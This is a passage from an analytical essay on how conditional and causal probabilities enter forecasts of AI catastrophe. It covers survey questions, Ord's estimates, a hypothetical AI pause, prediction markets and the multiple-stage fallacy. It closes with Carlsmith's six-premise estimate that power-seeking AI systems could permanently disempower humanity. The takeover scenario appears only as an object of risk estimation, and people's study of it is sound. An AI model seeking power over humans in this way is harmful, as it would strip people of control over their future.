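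But the 2.9% figure allows for better alignment methods, which the book's premise excludes, so it isn't quite the blogger's probability for the title claim. A comment under Harms's essay quotes the blogger's definition of the second step, which says ordinary training fails if building superintelligence with roughly current methods would kill or disempower everyone. Taken literally, this means the blogger gives a 30% probability to something very close to the title claim. If the chances of a timely shutdown and of the AI being too weak still apply, and are the same without the better methods, the probability is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 10%. Both figures are several times the 2.6% that readers of the review are likely to remember, but still far from what Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

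Harms also objects more generally to multiplying stages, which Yudkowsky had earlier named the "multiple stage fallacy". He says people don't revise their later estimates enough after supposing that the earlier steps have gone wrong. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. The blogger replies that he did condition on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply at all. Harms is persuasive on at least one detail. The blogger lists steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning as one reason to think more sophisticated methods would succeed, but by that stage we are already supposing that ordinary training of this kind has failed.

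Harms also shows that the method can produce alarming numbers as easily as reassuring ones. If someone splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, the chance that humanity dies out within the hundred years is 63%.

The objection about other routes applies the lower bound. Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps gives the probability of one kind of catastrophe, and the overall risk must be at least that high. The blogger separately estimates an 8% chance of catastrophe from human misuse of AI, which would raise the total to 10.6% if the two kinds don't overlap. Harms adds that people might gradually lose power to AI without any of the listed steps, and that there may be other routes nobody has thought of.

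The two also disagree about how to treat a possible ban, which the blogger counts within his 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Harms objects to reasoning "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low", where P(doom) is slang for someone's overall probability of an AI catastrophe. He describes his own side as predicting "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". A forecast ought to include the chance that people stop, so his objection goes too far as a criticism of forecasting. It is a fair criticism of anyone who uses a low forecast to argue against stopping, because the low number may depend on people stopping.

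Harms is less convincing when he says that the book argues that everyone will die, but not that readers should be more than 90% confident of it. According to Adams's thesis, fully accepting the title claim is the same as giving everyone's death a very high probability, supposing somebody builds superintelligence. Harms can fairly say that one short introductory book doesn't have to give a newcomer enough evidence to share its authors' confidence.

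### Survey questions with an assumed premise

Surveys of AI researchers mix conditional and overall questions, sometimes in the same questionnaire. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers both kinds in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question, as reproduced on the prediction site Manifold in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

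*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the researchers a question without that assumption, requesting their probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The median for the "extremely bad" category was also 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This match doesn't show that the researchers are certain HLMI will exist, because the two questions describe different outcomes and people who answer such questions tend to choose round numbers. A respondent might give extinction a 5% chance if HLMI exists and give HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing. By the bounds above, their overall probability of extinction from AI would be between 4% and 24%, and probably close to 4% unless they also see a serious danger in weaker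 systems. Quoting the 5% as their forecast would then be a small error, but it would be a large one if they gave HLMI only a 10% chance.

The 2023 survey still seems to be the latest with published results. AI Impacts ran it again in 2024, and its leader, Katja Grace, wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' opinions.

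A single word can introduce a premise. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience and added "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The organisers list the added word as one possible reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, different answer formats and more than two years of AI progress. How much of the gap the word explains is unknown, because no second group answered the original question for comparison.

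*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes its premises much more visible. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, a method in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of the group. They rated 24 risks under two suppositions about the period from 2025 to 2030. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Supposing that people put pragmatic safeguards in place, they gave only five risks a chance that high. Each list depends on its supposition, so neither is a forecast. If these were the only two possibilities, an expert's overall probability for each risk would lie somewhere between the two answers, depending on how likely they thought the safeguards were. But things could also go worse than business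 as usual, so the overall probability could be higher than both answers.

### Ord's two estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that his risk estimates already allow for the possibility that humanity starts to take the risks very seriously. They would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, but he thinks they would have been misleading, because people will probably respond. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects people to remove one before it is time to pull the trigger.

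If we take the picture literally, the risk from all sources is one in three without a serious response and one in six overall. Ord presumably didn't intend such precision, but the numbers show how his two estimates constrain each other. By the ceiling derived earlier, he can't give business as usual more than a 50% chance, since (1/6)/(1/3) is one half. If he gave it 20%, his risk given a serious response would have to be one in eight:

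0.20 × 1/3 + 0.80 × 1/8 = 1/6.

Ord's figure for AI also contains a conditional probability. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at about one in ten. He starts from roughly a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task arrives in that time. If the danger comes almost entirely from such AI, the risk given that it arrives is about one in five. The risk would be higher still if it arrived and nobody responded seriously. Only the one in ten is Ord's forecast of AI risk, though a newspaper could quote any of these figures as his estimate.

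In a later discussion of how the risks had changed, Ord distinguishes lowering a risk from discovering that it was always lower. With climate change, people reduced the danger by cutting emissions below business as usual. Scientists also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which lowered the estimate of the danger. A fall in someone's overall probability of AI catastrophe can likewise have either explanation. The person may have become more confident that developers will take precautions, or may have learned that AI without precautions is less dangerous than it seemed. In the first case, the probability of catastrophe without precautions has not changed, so the fall gives developers no reason to take fewer precautions.

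### Declining to give an overall number

Some analysts make only the conditional claim. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe several ways AI could contribute to extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment. They don't assume that anyone will build human-level AI or that future systems will seek power, and they label arguments that involve such systems as conditional. They also decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

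They do set out how an overall number would have to be put together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E now be any of their three permanent outcomes. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E and not-C).

The last term covers cases such as a gradual loss of human influence without any disaster. With invented values of 5% for C and 20% for E given C, the first term contributes 1%. If recovery from such a catastrophe were almost impossible, P(E given C) would be close to 100%, but the first term would still contribute no more than 5%. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step of a route doesn't automatically support the whole route, and that the equation doesn't show how a catastrophe would become permanent.

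Declining to estimate P(C) is consistent, but some readers need an estimate. An engineer designing safeguards can use an account of how a failure might spread without knowing how likely the failure is. But a finance minister dividing money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness needs at least a rough estimate of P(C), and will have to find one elsewhere.

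## Does "given that it is true" mean the same as "if it were true"?

The two phrases differ in meaning. We use "given that H is true" to say what we would expect on learning that H is the case, and "if H were true" to say what would happen if something made it the case. The invented analyst puts the chance of humans losing control at 40% given that all leading developers drop safety testing, and at 2% given that at least one keeps testing. These figures don't show that dropping the tests would cause the extra risk. The developers might all drop testing only in the middle of a desperate race, which would be dangerous with or without tests.

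The standard illustration is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, which Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, gives in much this form:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then somebody else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, then somebody else would have.

Most people accept the first sentence because they are sure that somebody killed Kennedy. The second is much harder to believe, since it requires another assassin who would have succeeded if Oswald had not. Philosophers call the supposition in the first sentence indicative and the one in the second subjunctive. Eva and colleagues explain that people making an indicative supposition adjust their opinions as if they had learned that the premise was true. People making a subjunctive supposition adjust them as if a "local miracle" had made it true.

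### Conditioning and imaging

Each kind of supposition has its own rule for moving probability between possible worlds. Suppose someone considers three worlds possible: Oswald killed Kennedy, someone else did, or nobody did and the death was faked. The premise is that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, and the starting probabilities in the table are invented.

| World | Before | After conditioning | After imaging |
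|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald killed Kennedy | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone else killed Kennedy | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| Nobody killed Kennedy | 1% | 10% | 91% |

Conditioning, the rule behind the ratio formula, removes the Oswald world and multiplies the two remaining probabilities by ten so that they add up to 100%. The person is then 90% confident that someone else did it.

David Lewis proposed the other rule, imaging, in 1976. Worlds in which the premise is true keep their probability, and the probability of every other world moves to the most similar world in which the premise is true. If Oswald acted alone, the most similar world in which he didn't kill Kennedy is one where he fires and misses, and Kennedy leaves Dallas alive. The 90% assigned to Oswald therefore moves to "nobody killed Kennedy", and the probability that someone else would have killed Kennedy stays at 9%.

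Lewis pointed out that each rule makes the smallest possible change, in a different sense. Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the worlds where the premise is true, so "someone else" is still nine times as probable as "nobody". Imaging changes that ratio, but it moves the probability of each world where the premise is false only to the most similar world where it is true.

Imaging also requires information about which worlds are most similar, which the probabilities don't contain. Someone who thinks a second gunman stood ready in case Oswald missed would move the 90% to "someone else" instead, for a total of 99%. Two people can therefore agree on every probability in the "before" column and still disagree about what would have happened. Lewis at first assumed that each world has a single nearest world where the premise holds. He later dropped this assumption, and in the generalised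 version of imaging a world's probability can be divided among several others.

Imaging gives an answer even when the premise has a probability of zero, as long as there is some world for the probability to move to. The probability it gives E is also the probability of the statement "if H were true, E would be true", if we follow the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in counting that statement as true in a world when E holds in the nearest world where H does. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, nobody would have" is then true in the Oswald world and in the world where nobody killed him, which together have a probability of 91%. Lewis's theorem shows that no statement can have this relation to conditional probability.

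Eva and colleagues asked whether the two rules correspond to two ways of changing one's mind. In their example, Philippa looks into a dim room that contains a book and a magazine. She can tell only that one is on the table and the other is on the floor. If she learns that the book is on the floor, she should conclude that the magazine is on the table. But if she asks what would be true if the book were on the floor, she has no reason to suppose that the magazine would have moved, so it could still be in either place.

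Logicians already had a theory of yes-or-no belief for each of these two situations. AGM describes people who learn more about a world that stays the same, and KM describes people who record a change in the world. To compare these theories with the rules for probabilities, Eva and colleagues count people as believing whatever they find probable enough. They prove that conditioning satisfies every AGM principle if people's beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences, and the threshold for belief is no higher than about 0.62. Imaging satisfies every KM principle at any threshold above one half, if people's beliefs also include the consequences of the "would" conditionals they accept.

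The crossed pairs, imaging with AGM and conditioning with KM, don't match under any comparable conditions. Imaging violates the AGM principle that a supposition compatible with all of a person's beliefs shouldn't make them give up any of those beliefs. Conditioning violates the KM principle that people should work out the effect of the supposition separately in each world they consider possible and then pool the results.

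Edgington thinks one rule covers both sentences about Kennedy. She takes both to express conditional probabilities, but from different points in time. The first gives the speaker's present confidence that someone else did it, supposing that Oswald didn't. The second concerns how likely it was in 1963 that someone else would kill Kennedy if Oswald didn't.

Edgington's main argument comes from uncertain cases. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that an operation will cure a patient, but the patient declines it. The doctor can still say that it would very likely have worked. But on Lewis's account, "the patient would have been cured" is true only if the operation succeeds in all the nearest worlds where it takes place. The doctor knows that it fails in some of them, and so would have to call the sentence certainly false. Edgington concludes that "would" sentences have probabilities but are neither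 true nor false. Hájek (2014) replies that this view creates problems of its own, though he also rejects Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts.

### Observing and intervening

Similarity between worlds is a vague basis for a risk estimate. In *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) replace it with a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. They derive both kinds of supposition from a single model.

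In their example, Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5%. A fire sets off the alarm 98% of the time, and it goes off 15% of the time when there is no fire. When the alarm goes off, her colleagues evacuate 98% of the time. When Alice supposes indicatively that the alarm has gone off, she treats it as something she has observed. Her probability of an evacuation rises from 16% to 98%, and her probability of a fire rises from 0.5% to 3.2%, because fires set off the alarm.

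When she supposes it subjunctively, she treats the alarm as set off from outside the model by a person or a malfunction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this an intervention. She deletes every arrow that points into the alarm, sets the alarm to "on", and recalculates. The probability of an evacuation is again 98%, but the probability of a fire stays at 0.5%, since the alarm no longer depends on whether there is one. Pearl uses a "do" operator to write the probability of E if one brings H about as P(E given do(H)), which distinguishes it from P(E given H), the probability of E if one observes H.

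Gebharter and colleagues show that observation in the model gives the same results as conditioning, and that intervention is a form of generalised imaging. They also find that if nothing restricts how probability moves between worlds, imaging can produce any redistribution, including one in which supposing the alarm makes a fire more likely. They conclude that causal knowledge has to guide the redistribution. Their own version gives the right totals, but it ignores similarity between worlds and redistributes every world's probability in the same proportions. It therefore drops the notion of a nearest world, on which Lewis based imaging.

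### Why a helpful pause can look harmful

The gap between observing and intervening can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) is hard, and a 70% chance that it is easy. Governments are more likely to pause AI development if it is hard, because there are more alarming incidents. They pause with a probability of 50% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. In 10,000 imagined futures, this gives:

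| Alignment | Pause | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 1,500 | 30% | 450 |
| Hard | No | 1,500 | 50% | 750 |
| Easy | Yes | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Easy | No | 6,300 | 4% | 252 |

A pause lowers the risk whether alignment is hard or easy. But catastrophe occurs in 21% of the futures with a pause (464 of 2,200) and 13% of those without one (1,002 of 7,800). Someone who compared these two percentages would conclude that pausing raises the risk.

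To find the effect of a pause, the analyst deletes the arrow from alignment difficulty to the pause and imagines a pause in all 10,000 futures. Alignment is still hard in 3,000 of them, and 30% of those, or 900, end in catastrophe. It is easy in the other 7,000, and 2% of those, or 140, end in catastrophe. The total is 1,040 catastrophes, a risk of about 10%. If nobody pauses in any future, the same calculation gives 1,500 + 280 = 1,780 catastrophes, or about 18%. A pause would therefore cut the risk by about 40%.

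The two calculations use the same risks and differ only in how they weight them:

P(E given pause) = 0.68 × 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.02 ≈ 0.21

P(E given do(pause)) = 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10

The 0.68 is the probability that alignment is hard given that a pause has occurred (1,500 out of 2,200). Without a pause, that probability is 0.19. A pause is therefore evidence that alignment is hard, and in this example that bad news outweighs the good the pause does. Alignment difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the pause and the outcome, and statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

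Imaging gives the same 10% as long as, for each world without a pause, the nearest world with one has equally difficult alignment. Edgington's approach also gives 10%, because the difficulty of alignment was fixed before any government decided whether to pause. The chance of catastrophe given a pause was therefore either 30% or 2% at that time, and an analyst who doesn't know which figure is right should weight them by 0.3 and 0.7.

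AI forecasters already produce reversals of this kind. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), a writer at the forecasting company FutureSearch describes asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It answered 62% if the United States legislated a pause in frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave such legislation a 1.5% chance. Its stated reasoning was that a Republican Congress and a government keen to speed AI up would pass a pause only after a severe shock, which would probably involve damage. The writer considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast, but worse than useless to a policymaker who takes the 62% as the effect of a pause.

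### The dispute over conditional markets

A conditional prediction market is a called-off bet that many people can trade. A contract might pay $1 if catastrophe follows a pause and refund the buyer if there is no pause. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to make decisions, by choosing whichever option has the better price for the outcome people care about. He calls government by this method futarchy.

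The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that even perfect conditional markets would give the wrong numbers, because their prices estimate P(E given H) while decisions should be based on P(E given do(H)). In one invented case, traders think Tesla would do slightly better under a chief executive other than Elon Musk, but they have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin Musk. If the chair fires him, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may go on to damage the company. Tesla's price conditional on the firing could then be lower than its price conditional on his staying, even though firing him would itself help. Dynomight credits Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) with the first fully general statement of the objection.

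Hanson's main reply, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision depends on information that the prices don't include. In the pause example, if traders know that alignment is hard, the prices are 30 cents with a pause and 50 cents without. If they know that it is easy, the prices are 2 cents and 4 cents. Either way, the prices correctly favour a pause, because traders no longer learn anything new from the government's decision. Hanson therefore recommends letting insiders trade, or publishing what they know, and announcing clearly when a decision is about to be made. This would work better for a government's incident reports, which it can publish, than for a chair's grudge, which the chair has every reason to hide.

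Dynomight uses two coins to argue that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. When trading closes, somebody flips the coin with the higher price. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and holders of the other coin's contracts get their money back. If traders will learn which kind of coin B they have before trading closes, almost any price below $1 is a good deal for a coin B contract. If the coin always lands heads, the contract pays $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and the buyer gets a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran this experiment with real traders, they bid coin B far above coin A, though everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads.

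The prices corrected themselves after Bailey revealed coin B, a day before the close. Dynomight then described a version in which they might not. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that coin B's nature comes out. The close and the news are equally likely to come first, so the fair price U of a coin B contract before either happens satisfies

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U),

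which gives about 74 cents. If the market then closes without the news, somebody flips the wrong coin. The cost here is one percentage point, but it could be larger. By the same calculation, a trick coin with only a 43% chance of being the heads kind would still trade at about 60 cents.

Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem if low prices cancel the bet. Suppose two traders agree about everything that happens when the bet stands, but disagree about what the outcome would be when it is canceled. They expect the same payout under any rule, so they will pay the same price even though they disagree about how good the option is.

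In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the prices but before someone makes the decision. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he suggests holding a market just before each possible time, with waiting as a third option. News that arrives later can then affect only later decisions.

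Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. If a coin toss decides whether there is a pause, the pause can't be evidence that alignment is hard. Hanson imagines a decision maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what happens if the dice come up that way. Because adopting bad policies at random is harmful, Hanson suggests instead rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted.

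A reader asked under the post whether traders would have to bet specifically on the random rejections, and the pause example suggests that they would. If chance vetoes 5% of the 2,200 pauses, adding those 110 futures to the 7,800 that never had a pause raises the risk without a pause only from 12.8% to 13.2%, so pausing still looks harmful. But in the 110 vetoed futures alone, the risk is 35%, compared with 21% in the futures where the pause went ahead. This is the right comparison for a government about to approve a pause, and the occasional vetoes would also provide outcomes for scoring forecasts.

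People already infer causal effects from market prices. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) estimated from how two prices moved together that the candidate Graham Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The post acknowledges that this assumes the news mainly changed the probability of Platner dropping out, rather than the party's prospects in general. It adds that trading the conditional contracts directly, as Hanson proposes, would work better. Direct trading would remove the need to infer two conditional prices from one unconditional price, but it wouldn't show that Platner caused the difference between them, because a candidate may withdraw after a scandal that also hurts the replacement.

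A conditional price isn't in general an estimate of a causal effect, as Dynomight argues, but Hanson is right that the two can be very close when traders know what the decision maker knows at the moment of decision. A market on whether governments will pause AI within five years is far from meeting that condition, because many governments would be involved and their decisions would depend on incidents that haven't happened yet. Dynomight still favours more conditional markets, provided people treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to view sceptically.

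### Which question to ask

For prediction, the indicative reading is the right one. An insurer who learns that governments have paused AI development should use the 21%, because the pause is a sign of trouble as well as a remedy for it. The law of total probability also requires conditional probabilities. With the figures from the pause example, it gives an overall risk of

0.22 × 0.21 + 0.78 × 0.13 ≈ 0.15.

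Putting in the interventional 10% and 18% instead would give about 16%, which doesn't match the 1,466 catastrophes in the 10,000 futures.

For policy, the relevant comparison is usually between 10% and 18%, since a government can't make alignment easier by deciding not to pause. Those who accept causal decision theory agree, because it evaluates actions by subjunctive supposition. Evidential decision theory uses indicative supposition, so it seems to recommend against the pause. But a government normally knows what warning signs it has seen. If it also conditions on those, its decision may provide no further evidence about alignment, in which case the two theories give the same advice.

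A citizen can sensibly use both readings at once. News of a pause should raise their estimate of the risk from 15% to 21%, and they should still be glad that the government paused.

Ajeya Cotra's argument about AI takeover without specific countermeasures also makes most sense if we treat its premise as an intervention. If we learned that companies had taken only basic precautions, we might infer that nothing alarming had happened, which would be mild evidence that their models were safe. That inference does not apply here, because Cotra deliberately held the response to warning signs fixed.

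Grammar alone doesn't tell respondents which reading an analyst wants. Gebharter and colleagues mention the sentence that if the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle. It has the subjunctive form, but nobody takes it to mean that raising the flag would have brought the King home. "How likely is catastrophe given a pause?" is just as open to either reading. Two longer versions are clearer:

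- "Suppose you learn in 2030 that governments paused AI development in 2028. How likely is a catastrophe by 2040?"
- "Suppose a lottery unconnected with AI had forced governments to pause in 2028. How likely would a catastrophe be by 2040?"

The lottery in the second version gives the pause a cause that carries no information about alignment.

FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision maker who will decide soon. The forecaster treats each option as a separate hypothetical and counts all the consequences, including other people's reactions. According to the company, this works when one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, and the decision is close and hard to reverse. Otherwise, forecasters reason about how the decision might come about. These conditions suit a foundation deciding whether to fund a grant, but the company admits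 that they don't cover its own example of a pause, which would be up to Congress. Its evidence is also thin because it comes from reading the forecaster's explanations, not from comparing the forecasts with measured effects.

Even a clearly causal question can have more than one answer. FutureSearch points out that the effect of a donation depends on whether it is anonymous, because a public gift can attract other donors. Likewise, a question about a pause has to specify whether it covers only the countries that stop or also what their competitors do in the meantime.

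## What else must change when an unlikely premise is supposed true?

Anyone who supposes that an unlikely premise is true has to change some other beliefs too, because those beliefs are part of why the premise looks unlikely. The invented analyst gives a 10% chance to all leading developers dropping safety testing, partly because a desperate race to build powerful AI seems unlikely. If they all did drop testing, the analyst would have to take the possibility of a race much more seriously.

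Suppose the analyst gives a race a 10% chance, and thinks the developers would all drop testing with a probability of 55% in a race and 5% otherwise. This fits the 10% for the premise, since 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10. By Bayes' theorem, supposing the premise raises the probability of a race from 10% to 55%. If humans lose control 58% of the time when testing stops during a race, and 18% of the time when it stops without one, the conditional probability is

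0.55 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.18 = 0.40.

An analyst who supposed that testing had stopped but left the chance of a race at 10% would get only

0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.22.

The 22% would be right for an intervention, or for imaging that didn't change the probability of a race, but it is wrong as a conditional probability. A surprising premise can also be evidence of something reassuring. Developers might drop testing because someone has found a much better way to make AI safe, so supposing that they drop it should also raise the probability of that discovery.

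The effect builds up over a series of premises. Imagine a jar of 100 jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The first bean has a one in three chance of being blue, and if it is blue, the others must be too. Every factor after the first is therefore 1, and the probability that all 100 are blue is one in three. Multiplying the chances each bean has when considered alone would instead give about 2 in 10^48.

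### The multiple-stage fallacy

Treating the beans as independent is an extreme case of what Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms later said that Bentham's Bulldog's five-step estimate committed the same fallacy. Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination (1/64 is 1.6%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

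Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his 2015 picture of the race. He should have asked what he would think of Trump after seeing him win four times. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose that Trump is either a strong candidate, who passes each stage 80% of the time, or a weak one, who passes each stage 20% of the time, and that the two are equally likely. At the start, his chance at any one stage is 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of passing all six is

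0.5 × 0.8^6 + 0.5 × 0.2^6 ≈ 0.13,

which is about eight times Silver's figure. After four successes he is almost certainly a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 64%.

The markets' 75% is an imperfect check on Silver because, besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, traders in March knew how large his victories were and which rivals had dropped out. Trump's nomination also doesn't show that 2% was unreasonable in advance. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might not have been crazy, but objects to the reasoning behind it.

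People also make the separate error of avoiding extreme probabilities. To reach the markets' figure, Trump's chances at the last two stages had to be about 90% and 80%. Yudkowsky points out that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up. Someone who has read about the dangers of overconfidence may prefer 50% or 60% at every stage, so a motivated sceptic can lower the overall probability by adding stages.

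Even a probability that sounds high can be too low when many such probabilities are multiplied together. The writer Zack Davis imagines a claim that deserves a probability of 90%, split into 24 sub-claims that must all be true. A reader who gives each sub-claim 95% and treats them as independent ends up with 0.95^24, or 29%. Reaching 90% would require about 99.6% for each. Davis uses the example in a dialogue about whether humanity can align superhuman AI on its first attempt, when two dozen things might change at once. In that case the product is humanity's chance of success, so setting the individual probabilities too low would exaggerate the danger.

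The remaining error is to treat optional stages as required and so overlook other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky doesn't think this was critical to Silver's forecast, since a candidate can hardly win the nomination without delegates. The error matters more for AI, where analysts know less about which steps a catastrophe requires.

### Is multiplying the problem?

Yudkowsky goes further than listing errors. He says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks many readers have remembered the name of the fallacy and forgotten the mistakes it refers to. He jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that this equation is false:

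P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The equation, known as the chain rule, applies the earlier multiplication rule twice, so it always holds. Byrnes agrees that people misuse it by entering probabilities that aren't properly conditioned on the earlier steps, or by including steps that the outcome doesn't need.

He also gives an example of proper conditioning. Suppose an AI company has three problems in a row, and notices and fixes each one only after it occurs. An observer should now think the company less likely to prevent a fourth. If the company had prevented the first three, the observer could be somewhat more hopeful. In both cases the earlier steps are evidence about how the company works, and so about how it will handle the next problem.

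Yudkowsky's other target was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong and estimated a probability for each. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his estimates were conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that could scan it would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had left out other routes because he thought them far less likely, and he gave physical revival, as opposed to simulation, less than a 0.1% chance of success.

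Kaufman concedes that people find it very hard to react to an imagined success as they would to a real one. A comment under Yudkowsky's post illustrates the difficulty with Kaufman's own figures, which gave only about a 3% chance that someone would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later problems on the list less likely too. With around 30 possible problems, nobody can search for such explanations at every step.

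Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from business. To estimate what share of the people who see an advertisement will buy the product, companies multiply the rates at which people move from each step to the next. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a company can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Analysts of AI catastrophe have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which Kaufman admits is the hard part.

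Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, since Yudkowsky had offered only two. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, reported that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages "all the time". This is only an anecdote, but it counts against a general ban on the method. Making a single overall guess instead of splitting a claim can also hide how many things have to happen first.

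### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered what he called APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He gave each premise a probability conditional on all the earlier ones:

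| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
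| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith tried to update his estimates as he supposed each premise true. He writes that once we suppose the second and third premises, the probability of a very damaging failure "goes up a lot", because companies are then probably building dangerous systems that they are tempted to use. He went no higher than 65% because he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid losses on this scale.

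He also warned readers about all three of Yudkowsky's errors. He treated 5% as a lower bound because catastrophe could happen without every premise being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for other routes. When he put low and high values into the chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

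As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He kept 65% for the first, gave 35% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems, and gave 20% to the claim that unsafe ones would then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because the shorter one doesn't first suppose strong incentives to build APS systems, and he thought dangerous systems would look less attractive without them. By the law of total probability, his figures imply about a 15% chance of the difficulty premise if such incentives are absent:

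0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

So dropping one supposition changed his answer to the next question, as it should. But the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

### Soares's objections and Carlsmith's answers

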